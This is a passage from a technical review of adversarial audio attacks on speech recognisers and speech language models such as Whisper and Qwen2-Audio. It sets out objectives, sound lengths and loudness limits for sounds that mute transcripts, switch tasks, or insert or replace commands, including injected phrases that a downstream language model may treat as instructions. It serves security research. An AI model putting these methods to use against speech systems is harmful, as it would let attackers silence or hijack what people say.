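The success rate falls too steeply to be explained only by a longer target giving the decoder more chances to go wrong. Suppose each token had the same, independent probability of being correct. "To be or not to be" requires about seven correct tokens (six words and the end token), so a success rate of 66.9% means that each is correct about 94% of the time. The ten-word version, with eleven tokens, should then succeed in about 53% of cases.

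Lu and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the perturbation may have been too short. They found that the perturbations contained sounds phonetically similar to the target text, as if each were partly a distorted recording of the phrase. Ten words fit into 4 seconds at a normal speaking rate with little room to spare, while 26 words would require more than six per second. They did not try a longer perturbation.

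An attacker therefore has less control than the near-perfect figures for "thank you" suggest. In these experiments, the attacker could choose only between short, common phrases and silence.

### The loudness of the perturbations

Lu and colleagues disregarded loudness here too, and in most experiments the full 16-bit range was the only limit. The additive perturbations against the transducer and CTC all had the same average relative loudness, +6.0 dB on the standard test set and +6.9 dB on the harder one. Identical figures across targets and recognisers indicate that all of these perturbations had reached the limit. At +6 dB, the peak of the perturbation is twice that of the speech.

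A full-range perturbation is easy to hear. Its sum with the speech cannot always be stored as a 16-bit file, because the values can exceed the 16-bit range and the formula Lu and colleagues use does not clip them. Even the additive "thank you" perturbation that worked on the attention model was almost as loud as the speech. Because the perturbation phonetically resembles its target, it would have been useful to compare it with a plain recording of someone saying "thank you" at the same level. Lu and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the additive result depends on adversarial optimisation and how much on talking over the speaker.

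The prepended sounds against the attention model are more convincing. At −23.5 dB for "thank you" and −30.9 dB for the empty transcript, they were far quieter than the speech, and they did not overlap it. (With no speech playing at the same moment to mask it, though, a listener might notice a prepended sound more easily than an additive one at the same level.)

The transducer needed a much louder sound. When the prepended sound could use the full amplitude range, it produced an empty transcript for 41.2% of the standard test set, at −3.5 dB. Capping the amplitude at 4,000 reduced the loudness to −12.3 dB and the success rate to 28.6%. A cap of 2,000 reduced them to −18.3 dB and 3.3%.

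### A CTC recogniser that did output the chosen phrase

Lu and colleagues concluded that targeted universal attacks exist for the attention model and the transducer but not for CTC models. However, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *CommanderUAP* that Zong and colleagues, in the same year as Lu's study, succeeded with a targeted universal attack on the CTC recogniser DeepSpeech. CTC models are also vulnerable to per-utterance attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack could force up to 50 characters per second of audio, but its perturbations covered the whole recording.

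Zong and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech2, a recurrent successor to the original DeepSpeech, with a 4-second additive perturbation. They used only LibriSpeech clips lasting 2 to 4 seconds and cut the perturbation to the length of each clip, so it covered all the speech. The five targets were "power off", "open the door", "turn off lights", "use airplane mode" and "visit malicious dot com".

Their method has two stages. The first ignores loudness. It starts with one clip and optimises the perturbation until the recogniser outputs the target, then adds another clip and optimises again until the attack works on both, and continues up to 150 clips. The number of steps needed for each new clip rose at first but began to fall after about 20 clips. To explain this, the researchers treat the perturbation as a signal that the recogniser transcribes as the target, and the person's speech as noise on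 top of it. Once the signal is robust to many voices, it needs little adjustment for the next one.

The second stage makes the perturbation quieter by repeatedly multiplying the limit on its sample values by 0.8, until no perturbation under the limit works on at least 80% of the training clips. The first stage took 2.8 to 7.9 hours per phrase, and the second took about one hour more.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues report that the first-stage perturbations succeeded about 99% of the time but were very noticeable. The quieter second-stage perturbations succeeded 54.2% of the time on average, well below the 80% required on the training clips, so they generalised imperfectly. This is unsurprising with only 150 training clips. Even the quieter perturbations distorted the speech more than Carlini and Wagner's did.

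When the researchers cut the quieter perturbations short and played them alone to the recogniser, the first 60% was enough to produce the complete target phrase. They infer that the rest suppresses output. This fits the account of CTC above, in which the attacker must write the phrase in one place and force blanks everywhere else.

### Why the two studies disagree about CTC

The most obvious difference is that DeepSpeech2 received no clean speech after the perturbation ended, whereas the CTC recogniser in the study by Lu and colleagues usually did. In the standard test set, 736 of the 2,620 utterances (28%) last between 2 and 4 seconds, and most of the rest are longer than the perturbation.

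Coverage cannot fully explain a success rate of zero, though, because the sound from Lu and colleagues also failed on those 736 short utterances. If it had worked on half of them, its overall success rate would have been about 14%.

The training procedure may explain this. Lu and colleagues minimised a sum of losses over utterances that averaged about 12 seconds, and for most of these a 4-second additive sound could not make a CTC recogniser output the target. Because the loss $-\log P(y' \mid X)$ has no upper limit, these utterances can contribute most of the sum. Training can then slightly reduce their loss instead of making the perturbation work on the short utterances, where success was possible. Zong and colleagues trained only on clips that the perturbation could cover, and added a new clip only when the perturbation worked on all the earlier ones.

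The recognisers also differ, as one has a recurrent encoder and the other a Conformer, and neither study tests how much this matters. It seems safe to say that a fixed sound can force a short phrase on a CTC recogniser if it lasts as long as the speech, and that the negative result from Lu and colleagues applies to sounds that end during the speech or before it begins. An attacker facing live speech does not know how long the speaker will talk, so a 4-second sound would suit a brief voice command better than a conversation.

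### Erasing the speech and writing the command separately

Sun, Zhao and colleagues used two perturbations, played together, to attack Kaldi, an older open-source toolkit in which a neural network assigns a speech-sound label to every frame and separate components turn the labels into words. The first perturbation pushes all the frame labels towards those of random noise, so that the recogniser no longer transcribes what the person said. The second makes the opening frames match a synthetic recording of the chosen command. The recogniser should then output the command followed by a "[noise]" tag.

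They trained on 50 clips of 2.5 seconds each and tested on 100. Success rates for ten commands, including "take a picture" and "open the front door", ranged from 55% to 84%, with an average of 64.6%. With 100 test clips, differences of a few percentage points between commands mean little. Here too, the perturbations covered the whole clip, and they needed about as much power as the speech to erase the words.

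Jin and colleagues remark that two-stage methods try to make universal perturbations as small as possible and still end up with large ones. A more recent result suggests that this is not a general rule. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, which passes the output of the Whisper Large v3 encoder to a large language model. They made a synthetic recording of the target phrase and computed its encoder vectors $h^{*}_1, \dots, h^{*}_L$. Then they looked for an additive perturbation that brings the vectors of any recording into line with these, frame by frame:

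$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_t(x+\delta),\, h^{*}_t\big)\Big)\right] \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.02$$

The objective is zero when the vector for every frame points in the same direction as the target recording's vector, because the cosine is then 1. The language model receives the speech only through these vectors, so if the match is close enough, it behaves as though the speaker had said the target phrase. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, which are public, and never computes a gradient through the language model.

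Ziv and colleagues trained a separate perturbation for each of the phrases "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data". They tested each perturbation on 1,000 utterances from each of three collections: difficult audiobook speech, telephone-style speech in several English accents, and one-second spoken commands. The exact-match success rate, averaged over the collections, ranged from 72.8% to 92.6% depending on the phrase.

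The limit of 0.02 is a fiftieth of the full range. The +6 dB figure from Lu and colleagues implies that LibriSpeech utterances peak at about half the full range, so the perturbation would be at about −28 dB relative to speech at that level. The additive "thank you" that Lu and colleagues used against an attention model was at −0.6 dB. The gap somewhat exaggerates the progress, because they were not trying to make the perturbation quiet, but it shows that an additive sound can force a short phrase without drowning out the speaker. Ziv and colleagues did not test a CTC recogniser, but their objective might work on one too, since it covers every frame and does not involve the decoder.

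### Additive sounds that need no fixed starting point

The additive attacks described so far must all start exactly when the recording does. AdvPulse, an additive sound of less than a second, can start at any time. Sun, Zhao and colleagues describe an attempt to use it against DeepSpeech, where distance was again a problem because AdvPulse had trouble affecting speech far from the sound in the recording. It was built mainly for systems that identify speakers or recognise one-word commands, where a brief disturbance can change the single label.

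Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *SpecPatch* by exploiting a weakness they found in how the CTC loss is computed. According to Sun, Zhao and colleagues, the attack combines a short sound carrying the command with silent frames inserted to break up the user's own words. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 100% even when the user keeps talking, and target commands 287% longer than in earlier attacks of this kind. Sun, Zhao and colleagues give the rate as over 90% on ten commands when the audio goes directly into the recogniser. By either figure, a short sound can control a CTC transcript if the attacker also interferes with the speech around it.

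## Experiments with short prepended sounds on large pretrained speech models

Lu and colleagues prepended four-second sounds, which worked best on an attention encoder-decoder with about 10 million parameters. From 2024, researchers tried shorter sounds on models with tens of millions to billions of parameters. Most of this work targets OpenAI's Whisper, which can translate speech as well as transcribe it. The first attacks exploited the special tokens that specify Whisper's task and mark the end of its output.

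### The tokens that steer Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with matching text from the internet, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). In 125,000 of those hours, the speech is in another language and the text is in English, so the multilingual models learned to translate into English. A single decoder both transcribes and translates, and its vocabulary includes special tokens that don't correspond to anything a person could say.

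For each stretch of up to 30 seconds of audio, the decoder's input begins with a token that marks the start of the transcript. A token for the spoken language follows, then one for the task (transcribe or translate), and optionally one that turns timestamps off. The decoder then generates text until it outputs an end-of-text token. If $s$ stands for the opening sequence of special tokens, the probability of a text $y$ given the audio $x$ is

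$$P(y \mid x, s) = \prod_{m} P(y_m \mid y_{<m},\, x,\, s)$$

The software that runs Whisper sets the task token, so an attacker who can only add sound cannot change $s$. But every factor in the product also depends on the audio, so a suitable sound might make the decoder stop immediately or behave as if $s$ contained a different task token.

### A sound that ends the transcript before it starts

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a sound $a$ to make the end-of-text token the decoder's first output. With $a \oplus x$ for the sound followed by the speech, they solved

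$$\max_{a} \sum_{j} \log P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)},\, s\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|a\|_\infty \le 0.02$$

The sum runs over 2,864 clips from LibriSpeech's development set. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), and no sample exceeds a fiftieth of the full range. Each model needed its own sound. Computing it on one data-centre graphics card took about half an hour for the smallest model and 8.4 hours for the largest one attacked.

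They tested the English-only and multilingual versions of four model sizes on the 2,939 clips of LibriSpeech's harder test set. They then took the sounds they had trained on English transcription for the multilingual models and tested them on Whisper's translation of speech from four other languages. The table gives the share of clips with empty transcripts.

| Size (parameters) | English-only model | Multilingual model | French to English | German to English | Russian to English | Korean to English |
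|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny (39 million) | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| base (74 million) | 99.0% | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| small (244 million) | 98.6% | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| medium (769 million) | 99.5% | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Without an attack, the English transcripts averaged about 18 words. A random sound in the same position had no effect, so neither the delay nor the presence of noise explains the result. Raina and colleagues also checked that Whisper's speech detector had not marked any attacked clip as containing no speech.

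Raina and colleagues trained the sounds with timestamps off but tested them with Whisper's default settings, under which the decoder always outputs a timestamp first. The sounds still worked, even though the end-of-text token then had to come second.

The attack failed mostly on long clips. Depending on the model, the clips it failed to mute had clean transcripts of 31 to 79 words on average, compared with 17 or 18 for the clips it muted. The averages for the failures come from few clips, about nine at a failure rate of 0.3% and about 65 at the multilingual medium model's 2.2%. Even when the attack failed, it cut the average transcript from 75 words to 11 on the multilingual tiny model and from 43 to 25 on the medium one. Nearly all the errors were deletions, so the words that remained were mostly correct. Someone who relied on such a sound for privacy would therefore be least protected during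 long stretches of speech.

To see why the attack worked or failed, Raina and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each part of the audio affected the first output token. When the attack worked on the multilingual tiny model, the sensitivity averaged 835 for the prepended sound and 5 for the speech. When it failed, the averages were 101 and 192. The medium model showed the same reversal. A long utterance may give the decoder more speech to weigh against a sound of fixed length, but nobody tested this by cutting the same clips to different lengths.

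The same sounds muted 92.4% to 100% of clips from other English recordings, which included TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers reading sentences aloud. The translation results are much weaker, except on the tiny model. Raina and colleagues treat them as a test of transfer between tasks, but the spoken language changed too. Transcribing French speech would have separated the two changes. They also report that the attack tends to work less well for languages further from English, but the small model was easiest to mute on Korean.

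### Switching from transcription to translation

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, trained a sound to override the task token. They first let Whisper translate each training clip, which gave a text $y^{\text{tr}}$. They then looked for a sound that makes Whisper produce this translation while the task token still specifies transcription:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{j} \log P\big(y^{\text{tr}}_j \mid a \oplus x^{(j)},\, \text{task} = \text{transcribe}\big)$$

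They attacked only the medium model because smaller ones translate too poorly. The table shows the results for French speech at three strengths. The third column is the average probability that a language detector gave to English. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task token and sound | Limit on sample values | Output in English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
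| Transcribe, no sound | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe, 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe, 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcribe, 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translate, no sound | – | 100% | 17.4 |

The strongest sound produced translations about as good as Whisper's normal ones. But its amplitude limit of 2.0 had no effect, since audio samples range from −1 to 1, and it lasted eight times as long as the sound that muted Whisper. The attack switched the task for fewer than half of the clips when it used the same length and limit as the muting sound.

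For almost every clip, the probability of English was either near 100%, meaning the attack worked, or near zero. An average of 42.9% therefore means that about 43% of the clips came out in English. A stronger sound switched more clips to English rather than producing a gradual mixture of the two languages.

Raina and Gales trained separate strong sounds for German, Russian and Korean, which gave English output 95% to 98% of the time. The translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones, with BLEU falling from 18.9 to 13.0 for German and from 14.6 to 10.4 for Russian. Much of the damage came from extra words. The phrase "however, it is clear that" began 167 Russian translations under attack but appeared in only one without it, apparently as an unintended effect of the sound.

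Making Whisper translate instead of transcribe gives an attacker little control over the content, because the output still conveys what the speaker said. It would not hide a conversation from anyone who reads English. It is also useless against English speech, because Whisper translates only into English.

### Letting a few words through

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make the muting sound less noticeable. They attacked the English-only tiny and small models on 250 test clips from TED talks. With the original objective, they could lower the limit on sample values from 0.02 to 0.005, a 12 dB reduction, and still mute every clip on the tiny model and 97.9% on the small one. At 0.0025, the rates fell to 74.2% and 9.4%.

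The researchers also varied the sound's position. At the very start of the audio, a 0.4-second sound muted 99.5% of clips on the tiny model and 97.9% on the small one. When the sound was placed half a second in, those rates fell to 0.5% and 8.2%. The decline with later placement was erratic, and at 1.5 seconds the rate on the tiny model was back up to 91.2%.

Wong and Shen then relaxed the objective. The end-of-text token no longer had to come first, and the search instead raised its average log-probability over the first few positions:

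$$\max_{a} \sum_{j} \frac{1}{T_j} \sum_{t=1}^{T_j} \log P\big(y_t = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)},\, y^{(j)}_{<t}\big), \qquad T_j = \min(\delta,\, |y^{(j)}|)$$

Here $\delta$ is the number of positions and $y^{(j)}$ is the correct transcript. If the decoder outputs the first word, the sound should still make it stop after that word.

They conclude that this partial suppression is better than complete suppression, but their results are mixed. On the tiny model, a 0.3-second sound muted 87.6% of clips with the relaxed objective and 37.6% with the original one. For quieter sounds at the 0.0025 limit, the original objective muted more clips, 74.2% against 43.2%. On the small model, training with the relaxed objective did not converge, and the sounds muted almost nothing.

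Most results come from single runs, and runs varied widely. Two tests of the original objective on the tiny model gave 80.4% and 99.5%, despite using the same stated length, limit and position.

The argument that the relaxed objective permits even quieter sounds relies on a WER of 0.97 on the tiny model at a limit of 0.00125. But at that setting the transcripts kept about 90% of their normal length and the BLEU score fell only from 0.65 to 0.56, which is hard to reconcile with nearly every word being wrong.

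### Speech language models and selective attacks

Speech language models, which pair a speech encoder with a large language model, take their task from a written prompt. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. On Qwen2-Audio, a 0.64-second sound failed, but a 3.2-second one muted 99.9% to 100% of clips.

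On Granite-Speech, the attack muted 98.5% of clips under greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step, but only 46% under beam search, which develops several candidate texts and keeps the one with the best score.

Beam search probably rescued those clips because its score included a correction for length, such as dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. Without one, the empty output would have won, because greedy search outputs nothing when the end token is the most probable first token, and a longer text cannot be more probable than its own first token. Suppose the end token has probability 0.8, for a log-probability of −0.22. A 21-token text whose first token has probability 0.1 and whose other tokens have 0.98 each scores −2.7 in total but only −0.13 per token, so with the correction it beats the empty output. Beam search does not protect every model, since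 Raina and colleagues ran Whisper with five candidates and still muted almost everything.

Ma and colleagues also used the sound to override the written prompt. When the prompt asked for a French translation, the sound made about 96% of the outputs English.

In their most distinctive experiment, they trained sounds to mute only clips with a given attribute, such as the speaker's gender or language. A sound aimed at women muted 92.2% of women's clips and wrongly muted 14.7% of men's. With equal numbers of clips from each, about one muted clip in seven would be a man's. A sound aimed at men muted 71.2% of men's clips. Sounds aimed at a particular language muted 62.1% to 92.6% of clips in that language.

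Selective muting is therefore possible but unreliable. The sound is the same for every speaker and ends before the speech begins, so whether the model stops must depend on the speech that follows. This means the model still processes the speaker's voice even when it outputs nothing.

### Inserting, replacing and degrading text

GhostPrefix, the attack by Liu and colleagues, extends prepended sounds to three goals. Let $C(x)$ be the recogniser's transcript of the clean speech, $\ell(x, y)$ the negative log-probability of text $y$ given audio $x$, and $h(x)$ the sequence of encoder vectors. The first objective inserts a phrase $p$ before the speaker's words, the second replaces the whole transcript with a text $t$, and the third degrades the transcript:

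$$\text{insert:}\quad \min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell\big(a \oplus x,\; p \,\Vert\, C(x)\big)$$

$$\text{replace:}\quad \min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell\big(a \oplus x,\; t\big)$$

$$\text{degrade:}\quad \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{MSE}\big(h(a \oplus x),\; h(x)\big)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ joins two texts, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The insertion objective includes the clean transcript so that the search also penalises errors in transcribing the speaker's own words.

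Liu and colleagues trained the sounds on LibriSpeech's development set and tested them on its test set, feeding the audio directly into the recogniser. The 13 models were six sizes or versions of Whisper, three versions of the CTC recogniser wav2vec 2.0, and four models from Meta's Omnilingual ASR. Two of the Omnilingual models use CTC, and the other two have a decoder that outputs text token by token.

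**Insertion.** The transcript began with "Give me a wrong answer" in 97.6% of tests on average, and in at least 92.1% on every model. Measured against the clean transcript, the rest of the transcript had a WER of about 2% on the two token-by-token Omnilingual models, as low as on the CTC models, but 10% to 21% on Whisper. A Whisper transcript with an inserted phrase would therefore often contain other errors, which might reveal the attack.

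The sound had to be long enough to carry the phrase. On Whisper-base, the success rate was 98.7% with a one-second sound, 92.8% with 0.75 seconds, 45.5% with half a second and 0.2% with a quarter. On the CTC model that was easiest to attack, the rate was still 89.6% with half a second, but zero with a quarter.

For the replacement attack, the target was "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and only an exact match counted as a success. Liu and colleagues give an average success rate of 93.4%, although their results for the individual models average 94.4%. Whisper Large v3 was the most resistant, and even the longest sound succeeded only 83.9% of the time. For Whisper, they gave the first token extra weight in the loss because it is usually harder to control than later ones.

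The replacement results include no CTC model. Liu and colleagues trained 29 sounds, 13 for insertion and eight each for replacement and degradation, so they appear not to have tried replacement on CTC. Lu and colleagues' prepended sounds failed on CTC, which is a reason to expect replacement to be difficult there. But the evidence that GhostPrefix works across different architectures in all three modes covers CTC only for insertion.

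Liu and colleagues report an average WER of 1.18. All six Whisper models had a WER between 0.997 and 1.034, while the Omnilingual models had 1.51 and 1.81. An empty transcript has a WER of 1, because every word counts as a deletion. Liu and colleagues do not break down the errors, so the Whisper models may have output almost nothing, or about as many wrong words as the speaker said. The Omnilingual models must have added a lot of text, because their WERs are well above 1.

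### Why the degrading attack uses encoder vectors

For insertion and replacement, the attacker knows which words the model should output, so a loss on the output tokens gives the search a fixed goal. Degradation has no target text, and lowering the probability of the clean transcript had little effect on the larger Whisper models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the transcript changing with every utterance.

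That cannot be the whole reason, because the clean encoder vectors also change with every utterance. The difference may lie in what a single shared change can achieve. Suppose that the sound adds the same displacement $d$ to the encoder vectors of any utterance. Then

$$\|(h(x) + d) - h(x)\|^2 = \|d\|^2$$

whatever the speaker says. A larger displacement improves the objective on all utterances at once, so training clips do not pull the search in different directions. With the token objective, the same displacement might spoil one sentence and leave another intact. A confident model also gives very weak gradients at the start of such a search, since its probabilities for the correct words are already close to 1. This might explain why the token objective worked on Whisper-base and Whisper-medium but not on the larger models.

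A large enough disturbance of the encoder vectors can affect every later token, but comparing the vectors with and without the prepended sound is a crude measure of the attack's effect. The sound shifts the speech to later frames, so even half a second of silence would make the two sequences differ. A large difference therefore does not guarantee a bad transcript, and the evidence that the method works is the WER it produced.

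Ziv and colleagues also optimised encoder vectors, but moved them towards those of a recording of a chosen phrase. An attack needs such a target to control which words are transcribed, although moving the vectors away from their normal values can be enough to ruin a transcript.

### Four degrees of control

The table ranks the prepended attacks by how much of the output the attacker chooses. The sounds are the ones that produced the main results for Whisper.

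| Kind of control | What the attacker chooses | What remains of the speaker's words | Length of sound | Limit on sample values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Only that there is no text | Nothing | 0.64 s | 0.02 |
| Task switch | One of the tasks the model can perform | The content, in another language | 0.64 to 5.12 s | 0.02 to 2.0 |
| Inserted phrase | The opening words | Most of them | 1 to 1.5 s | 0.02 to 0.03 |
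| Fixed replacement | The whole transcript | Nothing | 2 to 3 s | 0.05 |

Longer and louder sounds were needed to go from silencing the model to inserting a phrase and then to replacing the full output. The task switch is an exception. It gives the attacker less choice of words than inserting a phrase does, but it needed a far stronger sound to work reliably. This may be because it has to change the whole output while preserving the meaning, whereas an inserted phrase is the same every time.

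More control over the text does not always make an attack more useful. A meeting transcript containing only one strange sentence would immediately arouse suspicion. An inserted sentence followed by what people really said could go unnoticed, and a language model that receives the transcript may treat it as an instruction.

None of the four kinds can match a per-utterance attack, which can impose a different chosen text on each recording. Liu and colleagues note that Olivier and Raj did this to Whisper with perturbations 35 to 45 dB below the speech. With fixed sounds, a new sound must be trained for each new text, and Ziv and colleagues ran 30,000 optimisation steps for each of their phrases.

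An attacker could prepare a collection of sounds and pick one when somebody starts to speak, based on who is talking or what the meeting is about. This would let the attacker choose between a few prepared outcomes, but not make an edit that depends on words the speaker has yet to say. For example, turning "do not transfer the money" into "do transfer the money" requires removing one word and keeping the others, and none of these sounds can do that on demand.

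## Predicting a perturbation from partial speech: theory and a first simulation

The generator in a predictive attack can keep revising the perturbation as speech arrives, instead of playing a fixed sound. Gong and colleagues were the first to state this as a formal problem and tested a solution on recordings of one-word commands.

### The formal problem

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the samples of an utterance and $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ the samples of the perturbation. Gong and colleagues require that

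$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1}) & \text{if } t > d+1 \\ 0 & \text{if } t \le d+1 \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the generator and $d$ is the lead time in samples, which leaves time to process the speech and play the sound. With a lead time of half a second, the perturbation two seconds into an utterance can depend only on the first second and a half. The attacker wants the generator that obeys this rule and changes the recogniser's output with the least noticeable perturbation.

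An attacker who waits to hear more speech has less of it left to perturb. A generator can play a perturbation throughout the speech instead of choosing a single moment to start. It begins with a guess and improves it as more speech arrives, though it cannot change what it has already played.

Prediction may work because the parts of an utterance are related. A speaker's voice and accent stay much the same from one second to the next, and the first words limit which words are likely to follow. The generator only has to predict a perturbation that will probably work on the upcoming speech, not the exact samples.

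The formula assumes that the generator receives clean speech. In a room, its microphone would also pick up the perturbation. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker cannot recover the speech from this mixture, so its generator uses only the audio it received before the perturbation began to play.

### Fixed, predictive and offline attacks at equal loudness

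Suppose all attackers face the same loudness limit, and let $\Delta$ be the set of perturbations within it. Let $S(\delta, x)$ be 1 if the perturbation $\delta$ succeeds on the utterance $x$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of generators that use only speech from before the lead time and stay within the limit. The best possible success rates are then

$$V_{\text{fixed}} = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_x\, S(\delta, x), \qquad V_{\text{pred}} = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathbb{E}_x\, S(g(x), x), \qquad V_{\text{offline}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\delta \in \Delta} S(\delta, x)$$

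and they satisfy

$$V_{\text{fixed}} \le V_{\text{pred}} \le V_{\text{offline}}$$

The first inequality holds because a generator can ignore the speech and always play the same sound, so every fixed perturbation is also a possible predictive one. The second holds because, for any utterance, the generator's output is in $\Delta$, and an offline attacker with the whole recording could choose the same perturbation or a better one.

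The first inequality requires that the generator be allowed to emit sound from the first moment. The formula from Gong and colleagues violates this condition by setting the first $d+1$ samples to zero, which excludes any fixed sound that starts immediately. Letting the generator play a prepared opening until it can respond to the speech would fix this. The opening does not depend on what the person says, so it needs no knowledge of the future.

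A fixed sound can do better than any generator that lacks a prepared opening. For example, Wong and Shen's muting sound worked on nearly every clip with the smallest Whisper model when it played at the very start, but on almost none when it played half a second later. A generator that had to stay silent for the first half-second could not have used the earlier position.

The ordering applies to the best attack of each kind, which may be far better than the ones researchers manage to train. In tests on full sentences, Xie, Cullen and colleagues found that their predictive attack caused more errors than an offline attack when the lead time was zero. The offline attack stopped after 40 gradient steps, so it must have fallen short of the best possible offline attack. In the same tests, their version of an older predictive generator did worse than a fixed sound.

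The size of the gaps depends on the goal. Some fixed sounds already mute Whisper on 97% or more of clips, so prediction could add at most three percentage points to muting. Prediction can help more when different utterances need different perturbations.

### A toy case

In a hypothetical example, there are two equally likely kinds of utterance, A and B. The attack succeeds on A only if the sound $v$ plays during the second half, and on B only if the opposite sound, $-v$, plays then.

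A fixed perturbation has to use one of the two and succeeds in 50% of cases. An offline attacker knows the kind and succeeds every time. A generator that can identify the kind from the first half in 80% of cases succeeds in 80% of cases. Gong and colleagues use a similar example to explain why prediction can work. In their example, the first data point falls into one of two clusters, and the cluster determines whether the attacker should push the second point up or down.

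A lead time reduces the generator's advantage. Suppose the first half lasts 0.5 seconds, and identification accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 80% over that half. With a lead time of 0.1 seconds, the generator can use only the first 0.4 seconds of speech, and its accuracy is 74%. With a lead time of 0.5 seconds, it has no speech to use and does no better than the fixed sound.

Listening does not always help. If 90% of utterances are of kind A, always playing $v$ succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose a generator identifies each kind correctly 80% of the time. When it detects B, the utterance is still more likely to be A, because false detections of B make up 18% of all utterances ($0.9 \times 0.2$) and correct ones only 8% ($0.1 \times 0.8$). Acting on these detections would succeed 80% of the time, so the best strategy is to always play $v$.

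### Why the generator learned by imitation

Gong and colleagues first describe the attack as a reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the generator observes part of the utterance and chooses the next piece of sound. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if the recogniser's output changed and 0 if not, minus a penalty for how noticeable the perturbation was.

Reinforcement learning is difficult here because the reward comes only after a long series of choices and does not show which of them mattered. Scoring the attack partway through would not solve this, because a recogniser's output on half a word is unreliable. Gong and colleagues note that problems with such rare rewards often need a lot of computation and suffer from unstable training. However, *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attack on DeepSpeech that used deep reinforcement learning.

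For adversarial perturbations, a convenient alternative is imitation learning. An ordinary offline attack, the "expert", can compute a good perturbation for each recording in a training set, and a network can learn to predict the same perturbations from partial speech. This turns a problem with one reward per utterance into supervised learning with a target at every moment.

### Five bursts of noise

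Gong and colleagues attacked an example convolutional network from TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The network classified one-second recordings into ten commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", with 88.7% accuracy on validation data. They assumed that the attacker could query it without limit and see its confidence scores, but did not know its architecture or weights. The attack was untargeted, so any change in the predicted command counted as success.

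To keep the generator's task simple, they limited the perturbation to five bursts of 0.01 seconds each. All samples in a burst had the same preset value, so the generator chose only when to emit each burst. They preferred short, loud bursts to a faint continuous sound because they expected a faint sound to pose no threat when played over the air.

The expert used differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. Each candidate was a list of five start times. The search kept a population of ten candidates and repeatedly combined them to make new ones, favouring those that most reduced the classifier's confidence in its original answer. It ran for 75 rounds, or roughly 750 queries per recording. For the more than 20,000 recordings in the training data, that comes to at least 15 million queries.

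Let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the expert's five times for recording $i$. The generator's parameters $\theta$ minimise the squared error

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_t \big\| g_\theta(x^{(i)}_1, \dots, x^{(i)}_t) - \tau^{(i)} \big\|^2$$

The correct answer is the same at every $t$, and only the amount of speech available to the generator changes. The generator cuts the speech into frames of 0.01 seconds, extracts features with convolutional layers and passes them to recurrent layers, which carry a summary of the speech so far. Two final layers then output the five times.

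In use, the generator updates its five estimates every 0.01 seconds. When an estimated time has arrived or passed, the generator emits the corresponding burst immediately. Running the network for every sample would require 16,000 updates per second, so it processes 160 samples at a time, which makes the lead time 0.01 seconds.

### What a generator loses by imitating the expert

The expert has the whole recording and the generator does not. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, a 2020 paper on reinforcement learning, shows that such a difference can make imitation fail through what it calls "policy averaging". When situations that look alike to the learner call for different actions, the learner learns a mixture of those actions. The paper uses a small grid world, where a learner with a restricted view copies an expert that always knows the shortest path.

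With squared error, the mixture is an average. Suppose two recordings have sounded the same so far, and the expert would place a burst at 0.2 seconds in one and at 0.8 seconds in the other. Predicting 0.5 seconds minimizes the error, but that might be a bad time for both.

In the toy case, before any speech arrives, the generator outputs the average of $v$ and $-v$, which is silence and never succeeds. Always playing $v$ would succeed half the time. When kind A has probability 80% given the speech so far, the generator outputs $0.8v - 0.2v = 0.6v$. This has the right direction but is quieter than the loudness limit allows, and may be too weak to succeed. A generator trained by imitation can therefore do worse than the best fixed perturbation, even though the best possible generator cannot.

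In this experiment, the expert's randomness adds to the problem. Differential evolution can return different times for the same recording when run with a different random seed, and both answers may work well even if their average does not. Gong and colleagues say a deterministic expert is preferable for this reason. A larger search made the results more consistent, but they had to limit its size to keep the number of queries manageable.

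The choice between imitating an expert and learning directly is familiar in robotics. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) compares the two in theory and on simulated walking tasks. According to the paper, imitating an expert that has privileged information takes less computation than reinforcement learning from partial observations, but has well-documented failure modes.

### Results on spoken commands

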